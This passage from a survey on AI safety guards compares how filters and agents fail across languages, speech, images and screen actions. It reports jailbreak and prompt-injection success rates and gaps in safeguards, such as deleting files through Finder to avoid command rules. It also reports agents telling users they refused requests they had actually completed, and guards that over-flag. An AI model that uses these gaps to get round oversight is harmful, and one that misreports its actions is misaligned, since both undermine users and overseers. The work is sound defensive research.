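Another cause is how models split text into tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary favours languages that were common in the training text, so a word in a rarer language may break into many fragments that mean little on their own. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) attributes its guard's weak results in Icelandic to this, since Icelandic uses the Latin alphabet but has complicated word forms. The smaller version of the guard, whose safety training included neither language, had an F1 score of 78.5 in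 Icelandic and 82.9 in Galician. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were justified. The explanation is plausible, but the scores alone can't rule out others.

Translation can also change what a request means. It may soften a threat or make a specific instruction vague, so that a guard reading the translation judges a milder request than the user made. Translation can corrupt training data too. AI models asked to translate harmful prompts for HaloGuard's training data sometimes refused. One refusal in Swahili passed a filter that looked for English wording, and it entered the data labelled as a harmless prompt.

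Poor understanding of the language explains only part of the problem. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. In low-resource languages, models often answered harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so they had not simply stopped understanding the language. Researchers could still detect harmfulness in the models' internal activity, but the signal was weaker. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar weakening in English in four of their five models, where the internal signal behind chat refusals weakened when the model chose a tool action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls. A model may therefore need training in refusing as well as more text in the language.

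### Guard models in Southeast Asian languages

In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) measured the gap on a large scale. They collected 29,604 harmless and harmful English prompts and translated them with Google Translate into nine languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao, Burmese and Tagalog. They kept all versions of a prompt together when dividing the data, so no guard could be trained on the English version and tested on the Thai one. The test set had 266,444 prompts.

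The table shows how many harmful prompts each existing guard caught. The false alarm rates are approximations calculated from the published precision, detection rates and numbers of prompts.

| Guard | Caught in English | Caught in the other nine languages | False alarms, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 58.8% | 49.6% | About 1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | About 2% |
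| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 45% | 45% | About 46% |

The smallest guard has no language gap, but it flags harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones, so its verdicts are of little use in any language. The other two guards have gaps of 9 and 30 percentage points, and both missed about four in ten harmful prompts even in English. Some of those misses may reflect different definitions of "unsafe", because the labels came from other researchers' collections.

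Detection fell further, to 41.0% for the larger Llama Guard and 21.9% for OpenAI Moderation, on prompts that also used known jailbreak techniques, which are ways of getting a model to break its rules. The English prompts in the comparison used no such techniques, so this drop reflects both the change in language and the jailbreak techniques.

Shan and Yang's own guard, SEALGuard, caught 97% of the harmful prompts, including the jailbreaks, with a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. These figures are probably optimistic, because they trained and tested SEALGuard on different parts of the same machine-translated collection. The harmless prompts also came from a different source than the harmful ones, so the guard may have partly learned to tell the sources apart. It is still very likely better in these languages than a guard trained mostly on English, but its advantage could be much smaller on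 requests from real users.

### Two opposite errors in HaloGuard

HaloGuard's developers first tried to close the gap by translating only the harmful half of their training data. The guard then learned to treat a non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It flagged harmless sentences, such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", with near certainty. A test that used only harmful prompts would not have revealed this fault.

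The developers paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that uses much of the same vocabulary on the same topic, such as a question about how investigators recognise arson. They translated both into every language, so neither the topic nor the script indicates whether a prompt is harmful. The finished collection has about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages.

The training data is still not balanced across languages. Harmful prompts make up 45% of the English data but only 25% to 36% of the data in the other language groups. A model could learn from this that non-English prompts are slightly less likely to be harmful, the reverse of the original error, though the paired prompts should limit the effect.

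Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller of the two released guards missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger missed 7.7% and wrongly flagged 4.7%. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes its evaluation as mainly in English, so these averages are weak evidence of how the guards perform in Hindi or Yoruba.

Checking the translations was also hardest in the languages with the least data. One translation model produced repetitive loops in more than a quarter of its Yoruba output. In a trial with Amharic, the AI model meant to confirm that translations kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30, although manual review found them accurate. The developers turned that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied on simpler filters.

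### From chat to agents

An agent can misunderstand a request and then act on the misunderstanding, so chat results aren't enough to show how agents behave. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated the instructions for 805 tasks from four English benchmarks into eleven languages, including German, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. They left the documents, code and tools in English, as a user in Seoul or Cairo would often find them. Each agent did its tasks three times in every language with the same model, tools and settings.

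| Type of task | English | Mean of the other eleven languages |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant tasks completed | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 32.7% | 47.3% |

The agents therefore became both less useful and less safe. If lower ability were the main factor, as it can be when an agent struggles with Windows, fewer attacks should have succeeded. The two rows come from different agents and tasks, and the attacks used simulated tools that may have been easy to operate. Still, the rise in successful attacks suggests that the agents' resistance fell faster than their ability to carry the attacks out.

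Success fell by only 0.1 points on mathematics tasks and 1.3 points on programming tasks. Most of the input in these tasks is equations or code, which stay the same in every language. The agent that lost 12 points on the general tasks lost almost nothing on mathematics, so the drop seems to depend on how much of the task is in natural language.

A programmer who writes in Hindi may therefore get a coding agent that is almost as capable as in English but refuses less reliably. MAPS doesn't test this combination, because for the programming agent it measures only whether the code gets fixed.

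The security result held when Hofman and colleagues changed the model, with an increase of 14.6 points for GPT-5 mini and 8.8 for Qwen-2. The cause of the increase is less clear, because the paper describes the attack texts as preserved exactly in one place and as direct translations in another. The agents may have been reacting to translated attacks or to translated text around the original attacks.

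### The institutes' joint tests

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission have run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Native speakers checked the translations and judged the results, which few other studies have the budget for.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested how two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded in chat to more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, especially outside English, but on privacy both models did worse in English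 than in their best other language. Both models are older, and the gaps were much smaller than those found in 2023.

The next exercise tested agents. It was under way by July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), so it also used models that are now old. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two unnamed agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of private information. In some, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user meant no harm, but a file or web page contained an attacker's instructions, or the request was vague enough to lead to a leak.

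The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. English had a slight overall lead only with the larger agent. The smaller agent passed 35% in French and 24% in English. Each result comes from a single run, and three tasks can move a score by two points, so small differences between languages mean little.

An agent's ability also affects its pass rate. An agent that couldn't use the tools failed the harmless tasks, but it could pass a task with planted instructions because it couldn't follow them.

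### Ability, refusal and detection

In the Farsi tests, lower ability seems to have made the agents look safer. When the user was harmless, both agents got higher safety scores in Farsi than in English, even when a file contained an attacker's instructions. The Canadian team that examined the records found that the agents more often failed to operate the tools in Farsi, and often only partly completed harmful tasks that they finished in English. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their ability improves.

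Agents in the Hindi tests also sometimes completed a request and then told the user that they had refused it. *Lumen-bench*, from October 2026, addresses this mismatch by scoring replies and tool use separately for 30 tool-using models in several languages. It also varies how much social pressure the request applies. Testers would need to score the verdict of a filter outside the model as well to see whether it would have helped.

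The Canadian team tested one such guard, the 2-billion-parameter model Granite Guardian, on the Farsi prompts. It flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about private information. According to the list of test sets, about 50 of the roughly 80 private-information tasks began with an ordinary request from a harmless user. If the guard flagged 96.5% of all the prompts, it must have flagged nearly all of those requests too. The result, which Seah and colleagues present as an additional protection, may therefore reflect a tendency to over-flag more than an ability to understand Farsi.

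Automatic grading can distort any of these scores. Two AI judges disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of the agent tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When the Japanese team tested requests from malicious users, human graders passed one agent on 33% of the tasks in English and 27% in Japanese, a difference of 6 points. An AI judge passed the same agent on 52.7% and 33.3%, a difference of 19 points. The judge was much more lenient in English, so most of the gap it reported came from the grading.

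Human checks on a sample can at least reveal this kind of error. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures how much less often open-weight models refuse in Somali than in English, and it compares its AI judge's labels with those of an author who is a native Somali speaker.

### Translated tests and native ones

Translating an English test keeps the items matched, so a difference in scores should reflect the language. But a translated request may be one that no speaker of the language would make. In the chat exercise, the Canadian team found a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that was meant to test respect for copyright. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so copyright gave no reason to refuse the request for the Cantonese speakers in Canada whom the team had in mind.

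Adapting test items for each language makes the tasks more natural, but they no longer quite match the English ones. For the Hindi tests, translators replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, and some bank account numbers with UPI, the Indian payment system.

Translating an agent test also requires tools that work with the translated text. In the Hindi tests, one agent translated people's names into English, so a tool that looked for an exact match failed. Another agent kept the original names and succeeded. Such failures can make an agent look less able or more cautious than it would with a real tool.

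A tester who relies on translation should ask native speakers whether the task can still be done. For MAPS, native speakers checked 2,200 translations and judged 94.2% of them clear enough to answer as confidently as the English original. These ratings matched the agents' success better than ratings of fluency or faithfulness did.

Bansal and Mishra tested their guard on two collections with local content. On IndicSafe, which contains material in Indian languages, the larger version scored 81.8, compared with 84.9 on an English translation of the same material. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which tests local norms, it scored only 56.8, while a guard made for English alone scored 67.4. The low score therefore seems to come at least partly from a lack of information about what is offensive or harmful in a particular culture. A guard can do well on translated prompts without that information.

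### Dialects and mixed languages

A list of supported languages can hide large differences within each language. Cantonese and Mandarin share many written words but differ in grammar, and Cantonese has no standard spelling. When the Canadian team machine-translated prompts into Cantonese, the output often slipped into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily. The models Vij and colleagues tested also mixed Cantonese and Malay with similar languages. A guard trained on uncorrected translations could therefore be listed as supporting Cantonese even though it learned mostly from Mandarin.

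Many people also mix languages in one sentence. Hindi speakers often use English words when they talk about technology, and may write Hindi in Latin letters. HaloGuard's developers told their translation models to write Hindi only in its own script and never in this mixed form. The resulting training data is cleaner, but it leaves out a style that programmers in India are especially likely to use with a coding agent.

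Some guards handle prompts that mix languages well. On a test set of such prompts, CREST's larger version scored 92.5 and Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9, although the two scored almost the same on the English benchmarks. DuoGuard scored only 53.1, even though it supports 29 languages.

Agents may also answer in a different language from the user's. In the institutes' tests, one of the two agents answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time, and both often wrote their working notes in English when the request was in Farsi. A guard that checks answers or tool calls therefore needs to work even when they aren't in the user's language.

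### What the remedies gain and cost

Developers can translate each request into English before filtering it, train the filter on more languages, or train it on a few languages and rely on their similarity to other languages. No study compares all three on the same test, so the gains in the table can't be ranked.

| Remedy | Measured result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translate every request first (MAPS) | General tasks completed rose from 35.8% to 42.0%; successful attacks fell from 47.3% to 40.4% | An extra step for each request, and any meaning lost in it |
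| Let the agent decide whether to translate (MAPS) | General tasks completed rose to 40.9%; successful attacks fell to 43.3% | Less predictable than always translating |
| Train on all the target languages (SEALGuard) | Harmful prompts caught rose from 15% to 97% | Harmful and harmless examples in every language |
| Transfer from a related language (CREST) | A guard trained on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, against 84.7 for one trained on Assamese | A related language with plenty of data |

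Translating requests into English first recovered about half of what the agents in MAPS had lost. This may slightly understate the benefit, because the tasks were originally in English and each request was translated twice, while a real user's request would need only one translation. Translation also works with any guard that is good at English, so a company can add it without training anything. Given the Hindi names that broke a tool, though, it is safer to give the guard a translated copy and the agent the original if only the guard needs the translation.

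Training on more languages shows the largest gain, but that gain was measured from a general model that had not been trained as a guard, and the 97% comes from the favourable test described above. The training needs only modest computing power, as HaloGuard's smaller version took eight hours on two processors. Most of the work went into preparing the data, which included nearly 780,000 translated prompts, and checking the translations for refusals, repetition and lost meaning.

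CREST trains its safety guards on only 13 languages. To choose them, Bansal and Mishra measured how similarly an existing multilingual model represents 100 languages, sorted the languages into eight groups, and picked one or two with plenty of data from each group. On eleven low-resource languages outside the training set, the larger guard scored between 82.6 and 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English.

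Support for all 100 languages is still partly a prediction because the published scores cover far fewer. The non-English versions of the main tests were machine-translated, as was the training data. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so the scores can't show whether the guard is too lenient in one language and too strict in another, the two errors HaloGuard made.

Training appears to transfer between languages. In Sindhi, the guard trained on Hindi scored 86.1, slightly better than the 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi. Across a group of Indian and neighbouring languages, training on Hindi gave 86.3, training on Chinese gave 82.7, and training on both gave 87.6, though some of the gain from using both may come from having more data.

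For a widely spoken language, training with balanced examples is probably worth the effort, and the guard will also answer faster without a translation step. For a smaller language closely related to one with plenty of data, transfer from that language offers most of the benefit for much less work. Languages with little data and no such relative are the hardest case. Translation may be the only remedy for them, but machine translation is least reliable in these languages, and fewer people can check it.

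## Gaps across text, images, speech and screens

People can also speak a request to an agent or attach a photograph of a handwritten note. A text filter may misclassify a Telugu sentence, but it can't check a photograph until another program converts the image to text.

A model can process speech or pictures without first converting them to written text. In a typical model that accepts speech, an encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, and a component called a projector converts these into the form in which the language model receives text. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) studies models built this way, and many models that accept pictures have a similar design. If a user types "please help with this" under a photograph, a filter that reads only typed text checks only those four words.

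Researchers who compare guard models run into the same limit. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) gives text-only guards just the text fields of each test item, and *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) does so even when the item includes a picture or a video. Some guards that read images can't process video, so *Multi2AV-Safety* gave three of them only the text of items that paired text with video.

### Three places for a filter

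A developer can convert a picture or recording to text and filter the text, run a guard model directly on the original, or inspect only the action the agent proposes in response.

Converting speech to text is the easiest method to add because it works with any text guard a company already has. But a transcript leaves out gunshots, screams and the speaker's voice. It can also cause false alarms by omitting background noise that shows a situation is harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests recordings of this kind, in which the words alone sound harmful.

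Transcription errors may also vary with the speaker. To build *VoxSafeBench*, a benchmark of speech models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran synthetic speech through a standard recogniser and discarded every clip with more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across varieties of Chinese. Some of the errors probably came from the speech synthesiser, but a filter that depends on transcripts could easily cover some accents less well than others.

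A guard that processes images or audio directly doesn't lose information to a transcript, but it may cover only the situations it was trained for. *OmniGuard* (2025), which presents a single guard for text, images, video and audio, tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard for conversations that include pictures. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled every picture safe when there was no accompanying conversation, though a product listing would correctly describe it as a guard for images. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which presents another guard for all four media, describes dedicated models for moderating audio as underexplored.

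A filter that inspects only actions is unaffected by the medium or language of the request. However, it can't catch harm in the model's answer, and it can't determine whether the user agreed to an action unless it also receives the request. Checking what an action did is more reliable than guessing from its appearance, but may come too late to prevent harm. *SCOUT* (2026) uses an AI auditor to review the record of a finished session and confirm the consequences of each suspicious action with tools. This approach suits testing, or finding damage afterwards.

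### The same harm in several media

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, put 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, making 23,328 items. The forms include plain text, pictures, video, speech and combinations of these. They first asked the model to describe each item and counted only the items it understood, so a model that couldn't make out a recording wasn't counted as safe for failing to help with it. The table gives the share of understood requests that led to a harmful answer for five of the eleven models.

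| Model | One medium alone | Text with one other medium | Text, sound and pictures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

VITA-1.5 has the lowest rate in the first column and one of the highest in the others, so testing it in only one medium would have been badly misleading.

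The comparison between the two Gemini models is less certain. Pan and colleagues combine the harmful-answer rate *A* and the refusal rate *R* into a safety score:

score = (1 − *A*) × (1 + 0.5*R*) ÷ 1.5

When all three media are combined, Gemini 3 Pro's rates (27.5% and 63.5%) give a score of about 0.64, but the published score is 0.75, close to the older model's 0.76. Averaging over several forms could explain a small discrepancy but is unlikely to explain one this large, so either the rates or the score may be wrong.

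MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 15.6% of harmful requests in plain text, 49.8% of those that combined text with speech, and 62.3% of those that combined text with writing shown in a picture. Pan and colleagues then trained it to refuse. Training on text examples cut the rates to 5.7% for text, 26.8% for speech and 40.5% for pictures. Training with the same method on examples that paired images with text cut them to 5.7%, 16.9% and 15.6%. Refusal carries over partly from one medium to another, much as it does between related languages, and the examples with images helped more outside plain text. The tests included no harmless requests, so they didn't measure whether the retrained models also began to refuse those.

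One explanation for the gap is that refusal depends too much on explicit wording. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired the same unsafe image with two texts that had the same purpose, one openly harmful and one innocuous. In two open-weight models, the internal activity that represents meaning was similar for both versions, so the models apparently interpreted the request correctly either way. But the activity linked to refusal was much stronger for the openly harmful text.

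Speech doesn't always make models less likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested eight model variants on 26,372 items in English and Chinese, and the models refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clear speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found small differences in toxicity. Phi-4's answers were somewhat more toxic for audio, and Qwen2's were somewhat more toxic for text.

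When asked to repeat, format or save a secret such as an account number or an API key (which programs use to log in to services), Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it in 23.9% of the text items and 77.7% of the clear speech items. The open-weight models had no such gap, disclosing between about 62% and 82% in both media. Wang and colleagues count any repetition of the secret as a leak, even though a programmer who dictates a key may want the agent to save it, so the difference between media is more informative than the rates themselves.

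Recognising a secret also didn't stop a model from disclosing it. Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of the English speech items as sensitive when asked directly, yet disclosed the secret in 88.8% of them. Checking separately whether a recording contains a secret might therefore help, even with the same model.

### When only the sound is a warning

In other items from the same benchmark, the words are harmless and the risk is audible only in the voice or the background sound. In one, a child asks how to drill holes in a wall with a power drill. A good answer would acknowledge that the speaker is a child and suggest getting an adult. GPT-4o-Audio answered every question in a child's voice as if an adult had asked it, and Gemini 3 Pro took account of the voice in only 39.5% of them. Text models given the same words and a written note that the speaker was a child responded suitably in up to 92.5%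 of cases.

A filter that checks transcripts has almost nothing to flag here, because Wang and colleagues removed every item whose words alone might have caused concern.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) addresses this problem by combining two designs. One component transcribes the speech and scores the text for each kind of harmful content. Another scores the sound itself for features such as gunfire or a public figure's voice. A rule can require both kinds of score, for instance by blocking a recording if its scores for a public figure's voice and for misinformation are each above a set limit. Such a rule avoids blocking everything a politician says, but it misses a harmful recording if either component does. If each component caught 90% of its cases and their errors were independent, the rule would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

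Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on speech in which the voice mattered as well as the words. They report that it got both parts right in 83.2% of cases, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3 used as a judge. On sounds without speech, the figures were 87.6% and 74.9%. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording and Gemini 3 took 3.2, but AudioGuard ran on a local machine and Gemini 3 ran over the internet.

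AudioGuard's lead is probably smaller in practice. Kang and colleagues built the test and trained AudioGuard around the same list of risks. Of the harmful recordings, they kept only those that an ordinary transcript filter had missed. Some of the reported figures also conflict. On one set of recordings, AudioGuard is reported to have judged both the sound and the words correctly in 89.0% of cases, but the sound correctly in only 79.0%, which is impossible if both figures cover the same recordings.

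Accuracy also doesn't separate misses from false alarms. A better test would pair each harmful recording with a harmless one on the same subject, as *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* does with 588 pairs. One of its harmless prompts is about how security teams contain malware. None of the studies described here reports separate miss and false alarm rates for one guard on the same content in text, pictures and speech. In October 2025, *Protect* limited its comparison of guards to text because it found too few that handled other media.

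### A click carries no command

An agent that operates a screen receives a screenshot and outputs mouse and keyboard actions. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the entire action is a left click at the point 512, 742. It contains no program name or path for a command gate to match, and the same click could open a browser or empty the trash, depending on what is on the screen.

The filter has to work out an action's effect from the screen image or from accessibility data, the descriptions of buttons and labels that applications provide for screen readers. *MobileGrail* (2026), a guard for agents on phones, receives both, along with the user's instruction, the proposed action and a short history. It judges whether that single action would cause serious harm that the user hadn't authorised. It can use text on the screen as evidence, but doesn't accept that text as permission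 for the action.

*InfraMind* (2025), an agent for industrial control software, has something like a denylist for the screen, which lists forbidden buttons and regions. That makes sense for one program that rarely changes, but on an ordinary desktop somebody would have to make a list for every application and revise it after each redesign.

The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. A dialog may open under the pointer, so a click meant for one button lands on another. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and sends the agent a new screenshot. This helps the click reach its intended target but doesn't check whether clicking there is safe.

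*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) measured how well models judge individual screen actions. Its test has 324 actions, each with the user's instruction, a screenshot and accessibility data. People labelled 80 of the actions as appropriate, 116 as irrelevant to the task but harmless, and 128 as unsafe. The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of them correctly. Its published scores imply that it stopped about 4% of the appropriate actions and allowed roughly a tenth of those it should have stopped.

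It did much worse when the danger depended on details of the situation. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds records of other sites. Clearing the whole history is quicker and completes the task, but it deletes records the user wanted to keep. No guard correctly labelled more than 57% of the 58 actions from tasks of this type.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then let an agent attempt 45 such tasks from start to finish. Without a guard, it completed 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guard, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that would have been safe. The agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the guards are all older than today's best models, and 45 tasks are too few to measure a small benefit. Still, the result is a reason not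 to assume that a guard that is accurate on single actions will protect whole tasks.

### What the makers' products check

Most firm limits in current products apply to whole applications or websites, because these are easier to identify than the effect of a click. The table is based on the makers' documents, including OpenAI's *Computer Use* for Codex and Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

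| Product | Main checks on screen actions | Limits of those checks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on macOS | The user approves each application; Codex can't operate terminals or itself | Most approvals cover an application, not each click |
| Claude Code and Cowork | The user approves each application; a scan looks for planted instructions | No sandbox separates Claude from the applications |
| Claude in Chrome | The user or an automatic review checks actions | A third mode turns off both |
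| Google's Gemini API | A safety system allows an action, requires confirmation or blocks it | The developer's software has to carry out the decision |
| Microsoft's API, preview of late 2025 | Checks for planted instructions and for irrelevant or sensitive websites | Website checks need the page's address, which the developer may not supply |

Terminals are the clearest danger, because an agent that can type into a terminal window can run commands without using its shell tool. OpenAI bars Codex from operating terminals for this reason. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude may click in terminals and code editors but not type there, though the approval prompt still describes this access as "equivalent to shell access".

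File managers remain a gap. On macOS, the user can approve an agent's use of Finder after a warning that it can read or write any file. The agent could then delete a folder through Finder without triggering a rule against `rm`.

Limits on which applications an agent can use can also have gaps. Anthropic warns that clicking a link in an approved email program may open the link in Chrome, even if the user never approved Chrome. The software can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening.

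For websites, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude must never take in any mode, such as making purchases or permanently deleting files. But in the mode that skips approvals, no automatic check runs on Claude's actions, so these prohibitions presumably depend on the model's training and instructions.

Developers who build their own screen agents have to supply more of the protection themselves. OpenAI's *Computer use* advises them to have the agent ask the user immediately before deleting data, sending a message or confirming a payment, and to let the user complete the last step of changing a password. Much of this advice is written as instructions for the model, which may not follow them. OpenAI also recommends allowing only listed websites and actions, a restriction that software outside the model can enforce.

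A model can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click. Anthropic tells developers to ask for any human confirmation before each action, because a batch can complete a consequential task in one turn.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft handle scans for planted instructions differently. Anthropic scans screenshots automatically unless a developer asks it not to, and if the scan finds something, the model has to check whether the instruction came from the user. Google offers a scan that blocks the action, but it is off by default. Microsoft returns a warning with the model's next action. These scans look for an attacker's text, so they wouldn't catch an agent that clears the wrong history by mistake.

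In the documents, the makers don't publish miss or false alarm rates for any of these checks. Screenshot size could also matter. Claude Code shrinks the screen of a 16-inch MacBook Pro from 3456 × 2234 pixels to about 1372 × 887, less than a sixth as many. A reviewer that received only the smaller picture might not be able to read the fine print beside a button.

### How media differ from shells

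As with shells, the same operation can take many forms. An agent can delete a folder with a command or a few clicks, and it can receive the request in typed text or speech.

But a shell has a grammar that a parser can follow, while an image has no fixed vocabulary and no rules for how its parts combine. If a denylist lacks an alias, someone can add it in a minute and test the change. A guard model has to estimate what a picture means, and fixing a miss usually requires new training examples and another test for false alarms. Guarantees like those Li proved for ShellPlan depend on a precise description of every accepted command, and nobody can write such a description for all possible pictures.

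Accessibility data narrows this difference on a screen, because a filter can look up the name of the button under the pointer, somewhat as a command gate looks up a program. But the application's developer is responsible for supplying that name, and it may be missing or misleading, like the labels that MCP servers give their tools.

A sandbox also protects less when an agent works through the screen. If the agent deletes a folder by clicking in Finder, Finder carries out the deletion with the user's full access, outside the agent's sandbox. To get the same protection, the developer has to isolate the whole desktop. Google and OpenAI both recommend running screen agents in an isolated environment such as a virtual machine or container.

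Coverage is also harder to define for pictures and recordings, which have no unit comparable to a program in a shell. The average therefore depends largely on which forms the researchers choose. Twelve of the 24 forms in *Omni-SafetyBench* combine text, sound and pictures. With each form weighted equally, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gives harmful answers to about 49% of the requests it understands. If 90% of the requests came as plain text and the rest as text with writing in a picture, the figure would be about 20%.
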